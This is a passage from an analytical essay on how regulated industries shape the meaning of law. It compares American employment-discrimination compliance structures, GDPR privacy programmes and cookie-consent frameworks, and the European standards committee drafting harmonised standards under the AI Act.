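| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The percentages can mislead because some groups held so few management jobs to begin with. In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the share who were white women rose from 23% to about 26%.

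The three programmes that did best all make somebody responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan, for example, sets yearly goals and assigns an officer to pursue them. Training, which tries to change how individual managers think, worked better for white women in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for progress.

These results complicate Edelman's account, because these symbolic structures seem to have worked. Her study with Petterson had found that equal-opportunity offices helped only indirectly, through recruitment programmes. Kalev and colleagues controlled for recruitment programmes and still found that dedicated staff made a difference. Their result deserves more weight because they had data for three decades, whereas Edelman and Petterson covered five years in the 1980s.

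Enforcement also mattered. After a workplace first faced a Title VII lawsuit, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 15%, and the odds for black women and black men rose by 3% to 5%. Lawsuits would probably not have had this effect if judges had made it pointless to sue.

The federal data put everyone above first-line supervisor into a single category, so they cannot show whether anyone became an executive. The share of women in management is also only a rough measure of discrimination, because a workplace can promote more women while still treating some of them unfairly.

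### The missing grievance procedure

Kalev and colleagues did not test grievance procedures, the structure at the centre of Edelman's account, and the evidence on these is more limited. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger found in 1999 that employers with a grievance procedure did not face fewer discrimination complaints to the government. This finding is ambiguous, because a procedure might prevent some discrimination but also make employees more aware of their rights and so more likely to complain.

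In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) studied 816 workplaces over about thirty years. They predicted that grievance procedures, job tests and performance ratings would backfire because managers resent controls on their decisions and find ways around them. They cite a meatpacking company in the 1950s where white managers told black workers that they had failed a test nobody had marked, and promoted white workers who had never taken it. They expected programmes that gave managers an active part, such as recruiting at historically black colleges, to do better because people tend to come to support a cause they have worked for.

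Dobbin and colleagues concluded that some popular reforms meant to prevent discrimination had provoked it, and that some of the most effective ones remained rare. They acknowledged that they could not observe managers' resentment directly and had to infer it from which reforms worked. Kalev and Dobbin, in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, added interviews with managers to data on more than 800 firms. They again found that "paper" policies often did harm, while recruitment, mentoring and task forces led by managers helped a great deal. The results for mentoring were more favourable than in 2006, when only black women had clearly benefited.

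If a structure hurts the people the law protects, Edelman's concern about deference becomes more serious, because a judge who rewards the structure encourages employers to keep it. But no study has linked the coded opinions to the workforce data. The opinions show which structures judges accepted but not whether those particular structures worked, and the workforce data show only average effects.

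Employers did not choose their programmes by whether they worked. *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) reports that 65% of large firms offered diversity training by 2005, although hundreds of studies going back to the 1930s suggested that anti-bias training did not change behaviour. Consultants had promoted the training as essential, and company lawyers had recommended it as protection. Dobbin and colleagues note that when discrimination suits were settled, judges and the employees' own lawyers also favoured familiar structures such as job tests, performance evaluations and grievance procedures.

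## What did consultants and software vendors make of the GDPR?

Privacy law gave consultants and lawyers a similar opening. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Some of its duties are vague. Article 25, for example, requires data protection "by design and by default" without specifying what a designer has to do. Companies must also keep records of what they do with data, assess the impact of high-risk uses in advance and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. The AI Act similarly combines vague duties with compulsory paperwork, so the GDPR is a closer precedent for it than American employment law.

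In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argued that Edelman's process was under way in privacy law, with trainings, audits and paper trails substituting for real protection. He interviewed privacy officers, lawyers, engineers and vendors' executives, many of whom he met at industry conferences. He also surveyed vendors and watched product demonstrations. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, including observation of engineers designing products inside technology companies. Paul Ohm, reviewing the book in the online journal Jotwell in 2022, put the number of interviews at 125.

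### What the vendors sold

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's main membership body, listed 51 privacy technology vendors in its 2017 directory and 192 in 2018. Waldman treats this as growth in the market. Some of the increase may only mean that more vendors wanted to be listed once the GDPR had made buyers nervous, but that can hardly explain all of an almost fourfold rise in a year.

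The vendors sold checklists, policy templates, tools for finding and sorting personal data, and software that kept the required records automatically. Some supplied forms that were more than half complete, so a compliance officer only had to add a few details. Waldman reported in ProMarket, a blog about competition and regulation, that almost 72% of vendors at some point marketed their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general. Most products addressed at most two or three of the law's many requirements. One Californian company with 13 employees, none of them a lawyer, advertised that its software "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation".

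These products contained legal interpretations. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that deletes a customer's data on request, which the GDPR requires with some exceptions. Somebody has to decide which records count as the customer's and which ones the company may keep. If the vendor's programmers decide, their answer applies at every company that buys the tool, and few of the buyers will see it. Waldman found that many vendors had designed their products without advice from lawyers or privacy professionals. He accepted that outside vendors can help, especially at start-ups that lack the expertise, but he objected to legal decisions being hidden in a tool's code.

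### Checklists in place of protection

Engineers inside technology companies faced the same task of turning legal duties into software. In *Plus ça change*, a review of Waldman's book, Cofone and Lalande highlight the engineers' repeated requests for objectives they could write code for. Encryption is one such objective, but users' expectations about what a company will do with their data are not, and companies left those expectations out of their privacy training. One product manager told Waldman that privacy was important at his company but that he had no idea what it meant beyond keeping everything secure.

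The GDPR's impact assessment should make a company identify the risks to people before it uses their data. In *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who also runs a privacy training business, that he had seen the assessment reduced at two companies to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. One of the companies told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box. The staff who had written the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

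Companies also changed whose risk they were assessing. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many privacy programmes he had seen concentrated on risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with a colleague who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". This is managerialisation as Edelman described it. Waldman grants that focusing on the company's own risk has a use, because executives who ignore privacy may still pay attention to a fine of 4% of revenue.

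Waldman's clearest example of an empty audit comes from the United States. In settlements with companies such as Google and Facebook, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts as the country's main privacy regulator, has required them to hire an independent assessor roughly every two years. In 2012 Google's assessor relied on the company's own answers to its questions when it reported that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. Waldman writes that Facebook was able to lie routinely to the FTC under the same system. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but the new settlement still let the company supply the documents its assessor would rely on.

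The Google assessment looks like deference if the FTC accepted the report without looking further. Waldman's other examples are weaker. He notes that the FTC once mentioned a website's privacy seal in a complaint, but in Edelman's terms that is only a reference. He also counts the GDPR's requirements for data protection officers and impact assessments as cases of the law absorbing industry structures, but a regulator who checks for them is only applying the statute, as with the AI Act's technical file. Waldman wrote in 2020 that it was too early to assess the last stage of the process because the new privacy laws were still taking shape. He had good evidence that companies were creating symbols but little evidence that European authorities were accepting them.

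Waldman later proposed that symbols could also enter the law through legislators. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), he pointed out that American legislators had introduced more than fifty comprehensive privacy bills in three years, most of which combined individual rights with internal compliance programmes. He argued that companies, officials and users had repeated these routines until they could hardly imagine privacy law in any other form. But the bills may look alike simply because their drafters copied the GDPR or California's privacy law.

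### Privacy officers with real influence

Other researchers had found privacy officers who did much more than paperwork. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. These officers regarded the law as a minimum, and some described themselves as "stewards" of their customers' data. For their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told Solove that they had also interviewed regulators and the companies' engineers.

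Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison of countries fits poorly with Edelman's theory that vague law encourages symbolic compliance. According to Penguin's summary of *Privacy on the Ground*, companies had the strongest privacy practices in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, companies tended towards compliance processes separate from their everyday work. These results suggest that vagueness can also help a good privacy officer, who is free to argue for more than the minimum, and that companies can easily treat a detailed rule as a checklist item.

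One of the privacy officers in Waldman's study wanted the opposite, asking for specific legal requirements so as to be able to tell the executives, "look, we have to do this". Both accounts could be true if ambiguity helps officers who already have influence and weakens those who do not. Bamberger and Mulligan chose acknowledged leaders, while Waldman also spent time with engineers, who, he had found in an earlier study (2018), were making many privacy decisions ad hoc. Ohm calls Waldman's book a "respectful corrective" to Bamberger and Mulligan's work, which seems right as long as it does not imply that the privacy leaders were wrong about their own companies.

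Neither project establishes how well people's data was protected. Both relied mainly on what people in the industry said and what the researchers saw during visits, and neither measured how much data a company's products collected before and after it hired a privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan also did their research before the GDPR applied.

Some practitioners think Waldman went too far. Al Gidari, a lawyer who represented Google when the FTC investigated it in 2011, told Axios in *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that internal assessments work well because employees lose their jobs and companies face prosecution when they fail. He added that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. Gidari had an obvious interest, but his practical point is fair. A former chief privacy officer in Chicago put a similar point to Waldman, asking, "What else are we supposed to do?" An officer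 who pushes the chief executive too hard may see the privacy office left out of important decisions.

Solove, who generally favours privacy programmes, asked Waldman what standard a regulator should use to judge one. Waldman answered that the regulator should look at whether a company's products materially protect privacy, and should not rely on internal programmes at all. He did not explain how to measure that protection. Without a measure, neither a conscientious privacy officer nor a critic can show whether a programme works.

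### How an advertising trade body defined consent

Consent banners are an exception, because anybody can visit a website and see what choices its banner offers. EU law requires a website to obtain consent before it places non-essential cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the preamble rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. The law does not specify what a banner should look like or how many companies may ask for consent at once.

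Software vendors responded to the GDPR with consent management platforms, which are ready-made banners that a website can install. These appeared in early 2018, and a handful of vendors soon dominated the market. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes how the platforms collect consent for many companies in a single action. At the five largest, one request covered a median of 315 companies.

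Many platforms follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, which IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, launched in April 2018. It works as follows:

1. An advertising company registers with IAB Europe and chooses from a standard list the purposes for which it wants data, such as measuring how well an advertisement performs.
2. A website installs a consent platform, which shows visitors the purposes and the companies.
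3. When a visitor clicks, the platform stores the choice as a string of characters called the TC String.
4. The platform passes the string to the advertising companies, which read it to find out what they may do with the visitor's data.

The framework turned a legal standard into a technical signal, stored as a string. A company that reads the string can see that a visitor clicked "accept", but not whether the banner offered a fair way to refuse. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) notes that the industry nevertheless presented the framework as GDPR-compliant.

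### What the banners offered

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) looked for the five most common consent management platforms on the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and found 680 sites that used one. It then checked whether each site's banner met three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by an explicit action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the banners met all three.

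The researchers also tested whether banner design affected consent by showing different banners to 40 volunteers as they browsed. Removing the option to refuse from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Although the experiment was small, it suggests that many people who clicked "accept" on real websites would have refused if refusing had been as easy.

Newer studies show some improvement. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to replay banners from 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. On their main test, whether a banner offered a "reject all" button, the compliance rate rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Their software missed about a third of the banners that lacked such a button, so the true rate was probably lower. Stricter tests also give lower figures. Dimova and colleagues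 cite a later, cross-country study by Nouwens's team in which 15% of banners met minimum conditions, and another study in which 72.2% of websites broke at least one GDPR requirement.

The vendors did little to bring about the improvement, and website owners made most of the changes themselves. The consent platforms' designs differed widely, although Dimova and colleagues had expected the platforms to respond to regulators and settle on similar, lawful designs, since one change by a platform could fix thousands of websites. Cookiebot's banners had a reject button on 55% of pages, while those of Cookies Consent, another leading platform, had one on only 13%. Platforms let their customers configure the banner, and a vendor that insisted on a reject button might lose customers who earn money from tracking.

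Compliance was higher in countries where the data protection authority issued clear guidance and took action. This is a correlation, and one member of the team works for the French authority, CNIL, whose influence the study stresses. But one of CNIL's cases offers more direct evidence. In December 2021 it fined Google and Meta because their banners made refusing harder than accepting. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. On this subject, at least, specific instructions worked better than the ambiguity that Bamberger and Mulligan had found helpful.

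A reject button does not guarantee that tracking stops. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* describes how, after a visitor accepts a cookie on one website, the browser can later send it back to the tracker from a second website, even though the second site's banner offers a chance to refuse. Counting buttons is closer to the law's purpose than counting banners because it measures whether people have a fair choice, but it does not measure how much data advertisers get.

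### How the authorities responded

The EU Court of Justice rejected part of the industry's practice early, ruling in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies. The GDPR's preamble already excluded such boxes, so websites that used them had been breaking a fairly clear rule.

The case against the Transparency and Consent Framework was harder, because IAB Europe did not run the websites or place the advertisements. It argued that it had only written a standard and that the TC String was not personal data. If it was right on either point, the GDPR's main duties did not apply to it, however its members used the framework.

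The Belgian data protection authority, which had jurisdiction because IAB Europe is based in Brussels, ruled against the organization in February 2022. It found that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller, which meant it shared legal responsibility for how others used the data. It also found that the framework had no valid legal basis for its processing, partly because banners described the purposes too vaguely for people to understand what they were agreeing to. IAB Europe had not appointed a data protection officer or carried out an impact assessment, since it did not think it had to. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to produce a plan for correcting the framework.

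IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred the main legal questions to the Court of Justice. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that a standard-setting organisation can be a joint controller if it influences, for its own purposes, why and how its members process data. But the court said IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for what advertising companies did with people's data after reading the string.

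In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, because the authority had not dealt properly with some of IAB Europe's arguments. But the court still held that IAB Europe was a joint controller for recording people's preferences in TC Strings, and it upheld the fine. It rejected the authority's broader finding that IAB Europe also shared responsibility for the advertising auctions that followed.

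### Did the industry's definition become the law?

The Belgian authority examined the framework in detail, rather than deferring to it, and found it unlawful. Two courts then held that the European trade body that wrote this compliance standard for its industry was jointly responsible. That ruling goes further than the American cases, in which no court held the personnel profession liable for promoting grievance procedures.

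The industry's definition still governed most people's experience of the web for years. The framework was almost four years old when the Belgian authority ruled on it, and seven when the Market Court did. Regulators who have not yet acted are not deferring to the industry, but their delay leaves users no better protected, and companies see competitors using the same banners without penalty. The €250,000 fine was also trivial for an industry of this size. Neither court banned the framework. IAB Europe revised it during the case, and websites still use it.

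The assumption that a click on a pop-up can express informed consent to the activities of several hundred companies may also have survived. Regulators and researchers now argue mostly about the design of banners, especially the reject button. That button gives people a real choice, but the debate is based on the same assumption. The Belgian authority questioned whether people could understand such a request, but most enforcement has concentrated on simpler matters. The consent platforms are not to blame for all of this, because EU legislators had made consent the test for cookies years before the platforms existed. But the vendors decided what the test looked like in practice, and the authorities have been correcting their version since.

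The authorities were able to correct it because the GDPR defines consent in some detail and campaigners and researchers could collect evidence without a company's permission. A chart on which engineers tick "no" stays inside the company. Most of the documents the AI Act requires will too, because providers must keep them and show them to the authorities on request but need not publish them. If providers of hiring software adopt a weak reading of "acceptable" risk, outsiders will find this much harder to discover than a missing reject button.

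## How much of the AI Act's meaning do standards bodies decide?

Harmonised standards could make part of the AI Act's interpretation public. If a standard defined acceptable risk for hiring software, many providers would follow the same definition, and outsiders could obtain a copy and criticise it. The committee that wrote it would have more influence over what the Act means than any single consultant or software vendor. The committee's actual influence depends on how strictly the European Commission controls its work and how much the finished standards leave for each provider to decide.

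### From a request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. They set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. A harmonised standard for the Act goes through five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request for standards on particular duties. It made its first request on AI in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025.
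2. National standards bodies appoint experts, who write a draft in one of JTC 21's working groups. They choose their verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex lists the provisions of the law that the standard covers.
3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for public enquiry, when anybody can comment on it.
4. The national standards bodies vote on the final text.
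5. The Commission assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, who can advise the experts but cannot vote or write the text. Five of them belonged to the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The Commission could have hired outside consultants for the final assessment of the standards but chose to rely on its own staff, including that unit. This arrangement lets officials catch problems early, but they will also be judging texts they helped to steer and may find it awkward to reject a standard after advising on it for years.

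The assessment follows a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should set requirements for the product, not for the company's competence or resources, and it should avoid interpreting the law.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials used this checklist to review every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission did not explain in its reply whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. This was still a real examination, a year and a half before the Commission accepted any of the drafts. American judges often gave an employer's grievance procedure much less attention.

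### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then the Commission's extension to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged the two organisations to deal with the difficulties inside JTC 21. It did not then plan to write common specifications, the official substitute for harmonised standards, but said it might fill the gaps with guidance, which carries no presumption of conformity.

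In June 2026, Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) approved an amending act that postponed the high-risk duties themselves. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason, along with member states' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. It explains that these delays had together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

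Standards are supposed to be voluntary, and a provider could in principle work out what Article 9 requires and comply without one. By postponing the duties, the legislators accepted that most providers could not reasonably do this, which is good evidence of how much the Act depends on its standards. JTC 21 had to reach consensus on a new subject. The postponement is not evidence that anyone on the committee slowed the work on purpose, and the Commission has not accused anyone of stalling.

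The delay will still have lasting effects, because it gives providers more time to bring hiring tools to market under the exemption for older systems. But late standards could lead to stricter checks on biometric systems, because providers with no standards or common specifications to apply when the duties begin could no longer choose internal control and would need an outside assessment.

### What EN 18286 covers

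The first standard to appear was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Sources date its publication to either July or October 2026 because they describe different steps.

| Date | What happened | Did it give a presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC issued the draft for public enquiry | No |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted the final standard | No |
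| 23 July 2026 | BSI, the British national standards body, announced its edition | No |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard became applicable after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal | Yes, for the requirements it covers |

Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, lists the Commission's decision as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and gives the dates of adoption and application. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

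EN 18286 deals with the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, which helps companies meet Article 17 in particular. That Article requires written procedures for matters including design, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff accountability. The law firm CMS explained in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft turned these items into controls that a company could put in place and an auditor could check. Article 17 takes up about a page, while the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), ran to more than fifty.

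The standard's legal effect is fairly narrow, although CEN and CENELEC wrote that it "changes everything". The presumption of conformity covers only the provisions listed in the standard's annex. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that JTC 21 was developing separate standards for the Act's other requirements, including risk management and accuracy. If our applicant-ranking company followed EN 18286 fully, it would be presumed to have a proper quality management system, but its software would not be presumed to treat older applicants fairly.

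The first duty to get an official standard is therefore the duty to have documented procedures. Companies can meet this kind of duty on paper more easily than any other, and the Commission's preference for requirements about the product is hard to apply to it. It may have come first simply because companies in other industries have run quality management systems for decades, which gave JTC 21 plenty of models to follow. But if EN 18286 remained the only standard for long, providers would know precisely which procedures to write and have a much vaguer idea of what those procedures should achieve.

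### BSI's early promise

BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) told companies that the standard could help them manage risk "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This was wrong on 23 July, because the Commission did not cite the standard until twelve weeks later. The phrase was also too broad, since the presumption would never cover the whole Act.

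Others described the position correctly. CMS had written that the presumption would follow once the standard was "adopted and cited", and Smith had written that it would "hopefully" follow. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the consumer organisation ANEC, said that the Commission was expected to cite the standard later in the year.

BSI's slides for a webinar on 21 July also inaccurately presented certification to EN 18286 as one potential route to presumed conformity (BSI, 2026). Under the Act, a company gains the presumption by following a cited standard and does not need a certificate. A certificate can help a company show that it follows the standard, but the company could also show this from its own records. BSI sells certification as well as standards, so it has a commercial interest in this distinction.

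Like the American personnel professionals who promoted grievance procedures, BSI told companies that a legal benefit existed before it did, and the benefit later became real. But the personnel professionals' claim came true after judges changed their approach over many years, whereas BSI was anticipating a decision that the Commission had been preparing for since 2023. BSI's error probably did companies little harm, because the high-risk duties had not begun. Still, it shows that a standards body can overstate the legal value of its own product even when the rule is clear.

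### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Companies were already using ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI, and firms sell certificates for it. CEN and CENELEC could have saved a lot of time if the Commission had accepted it for Article 17.

The Commission assessed it and refused, finding "foundational differences" in how the two texts defined risk and in the aims of their management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice usually means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

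The two definitions can lead a company to different decisions. Suppose our applicant-ranking company finds that its software puts older applicants at a slight disadvantage that customers are unlikely to notice and no applicant could prove. If the company asks what threatens its own objectives, it may reasonably rank the problem low. Under the AI Act, it has to consider how many older people lose a chance of a job, regardless of how likely a lawsuit is.

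Waldman found the same shift towards the company's own risks in privacy programmes. Here, though, a regulator noticed it and refused to write it into the law. This is the best evidence so far against the prediction that European authorities will accept whatever structures companies already have, because ISO/IEC 42001 was popular, detailed and ready to use when the Commission badly needed a standard.

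The older standard, ISO/IEC 42001, may still affect how companies behave. BSI advertises EN 18286 as aligned with it, but also explains that only EN 18286 was written for the Act's quality management requirements. A company will probably adapt an existing ISO system instead of starting again, and could keep its habit of assessing risks to the business. An authority would need to read the company's risk assessments to notice, because the list of procedures could look correct.

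### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in the EU, counted the members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. A questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025 produced a different result. According to the Commission's summary for the Ombudsman, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

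The two figures cannot both be right for the same group at the same time, but the counts may have covered different groups. The questionnaire was about the working groups, where experts write the drafts, and its results may depend on who chose to answer. The category of "independents" could also explain much of the gap. A self-employed consultant who advises technology companies might call herself independent, while a campaigner would count her under consultancies.

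Outsiders cannot determine the committee's make-up. CEN and CENELEC do not publish experts' affiliations, and their online platform identifies only the national body that appointed each person. The survey results are on the same platform, behind a login. Participants also agree not to reveal who said what, or whom a colleague works for, without permission. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on the committee's make-up.

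Even a reliable count would be a poor measure of influence, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes, not individual experts. Influence depends largely on who has the time to write drafts and attend meetings for several years, and a large company can pay an employee to do that. BSI lists AI providers, certification bodies and the legal industry among the contributors to EN 18286, along with regulators, academics and human rights representatives. Certifiers had a further interest in the outcome because they could later charge companies for checking compliance with the standard.

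The EU tries to strengthen organisations that represent wider interests by giving them annual grants for standards work on all subjects. These average €1.37 million for ANEC, the consumer organisation, and €366,000 for ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group that handles the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS also has a seat but seems mainly to monitor the work. The Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

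These arrangements make it hard to describe JTC 21 as simply an industry committee, but they do not show that consumers or workers can win an argument there. To find out, researchers would have to compare successive drafts with the minutes and see whose proposals survived, but the minutes are not public.

### What the Ombudsman asked

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of the working group on operational aspects and for the experts' affiliations. In August 2025 the Commission replied that it had neither. The Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force them to change. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including published affiliations and declarations of interest.

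The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards would involve both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She challenged that statement, which she found difficult to reconcile with two judgments of the EU Court of Justice.

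In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a new building, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard. The Court held that such a standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it, so the Court could interpret it. One reason it gave was that the Commission starts the drafting process and must subject it to "detailed monitoring".

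The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four of them, mostly on toy safety. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the reasons for withholding the standards. Outsiders will therefore be able to obtain the AI standards that the Commission cites.

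In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and assess the results. It maintained that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the technical content, and that it had no power to interfere with that content as long as a standard followed the proper procedure and matched the legislation. On access, it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the 2024 judgment did not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

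It also rejected using its expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude any company that provides AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This is a sensible practical objection to banning such companies, but it is also an admission that some of the people writing the standards have a direct interest in what the standards require. The objection does not justify keeping their employers' names secret, because disclosure would not exclude anybody.

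In April 2026 Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work and tried to include different groups, but she was not satisfied about transparency. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public might also have a right to see minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

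On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then, EN 18286 had been in force for six weeks. The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation that would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it, so it may come too late for many of the AI standards.

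The dispute over minutes matters because critics have their best chance of changing a standard while the committee is still writing it. A cited standard has the law's backing from the start, unlike IAB Europe's consent framework, which never had official approval, so the Belgian data protection authority could examine it afresh and find it unlawful. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but companies may have built their systems around the standard by then. The public enquiry helps critics comment on a draft, but it does not show which alternatives the committee has already rejected. ETUC edits the inclusiveness group's newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on meetings and their outcomes and is a useful but limited substitute for the minutes.

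### Can a committee decide which risks are acceptable?

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory objects to secrecy, but he also calls it "deeply problematic", in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, that the Commission has delegated public policymaking on AI to a private body. He says standards are being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. Before the Act was passed, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, similarly urged legislators to ask how much political power they were giving to private organisations, and to which ones.

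The usual reply is that companies cannot build software from a phrase such as "judged to be acceptable". CEN and CENELEC say that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into usable engineering practice. Small companies probably need this most, because they are less able to pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty. Product standards have also always involved value judgments. A committee that decides how much weight a ladder must bear is implicitly deciding how many accidents are tolerable, and few people think parliaments should set ladder standards.

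Fundamental rights are a harder case. Suppose our applicant-ranking company's software shortlists 50 of every 100 younger applicants and 44 of every 100 equally qualified older ones. A standard could usefully specify which age groups to compare, how many applicants to test and how often to repeat the test. Engineers are well placed to advise on all of this, but they have no special expertise in whether a gap of six applicants in every hundred is acceptable, or whether a more accurate ranking would justify it. Almost everybody wants fewer falls from ladders, but employers may gain from a ranking that harms some applicants, and those applicants have little say in the standard.

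The technical questions also involve value judgments. Somebody has to decide what "equally qualified" means. If the test counts an unbroken career as a qualification, people who took time off to care for relatives will look less qualified, and the results will understate the unfairness. Limiting JTC 21 to measurement would therefore reduce its power over value judgments but could not remove it.

JTC 21 could handle the six-applicant gap in two main ways. It could write a maximum gap into a standard, which would give companies certainty and let the public see and challenge the figure. A private committee would then have made a political choice, subject to the Commission's approval. Or it could require each provider to set its own limit, record the reasons and have a manager approve it. The company that profits from the software would then make the choice, although this option looks more modest.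 Two providers could choose very different limits and both receive the presumption of conformity.

Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting the law, which discourages JTC 21 from putting a number on "acceptable" risk. It should also leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to achieve without a number. If the committee resolves this tension by describing a procedure, a company could satisfy the standard by documenting its decision, however poor the decision was. That would be close to what legal endogeneity research predicts. EN 18286 cannot show what the committee will choose, because a quality management standard does not need to define acceptable risk. The risk management standard will be a much better test, but JTC 21 was still developing it in October 2026.

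Without a standard, each provider would make the value judgment for itself, usually in a document that nobody outside the company reads. The judgment would not stay with elected legislators, as critics sometimes imply, because the legislators have already declined to make it. The companies' need for specifics is therefore a strong argument for having standards, but it does not establish that JTC 21 should choose the limits. The Commission could set them in common specifications under Article 41, after a public debate about the figures, and leave the methods of measurement to the committee. It has said that it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. To judge that, it would have to do more than compare the standards with the Act's wording, which does not settle how large a gap is acceptable.

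## What do consultants, compliance software and in-house teams make of the AI Act?

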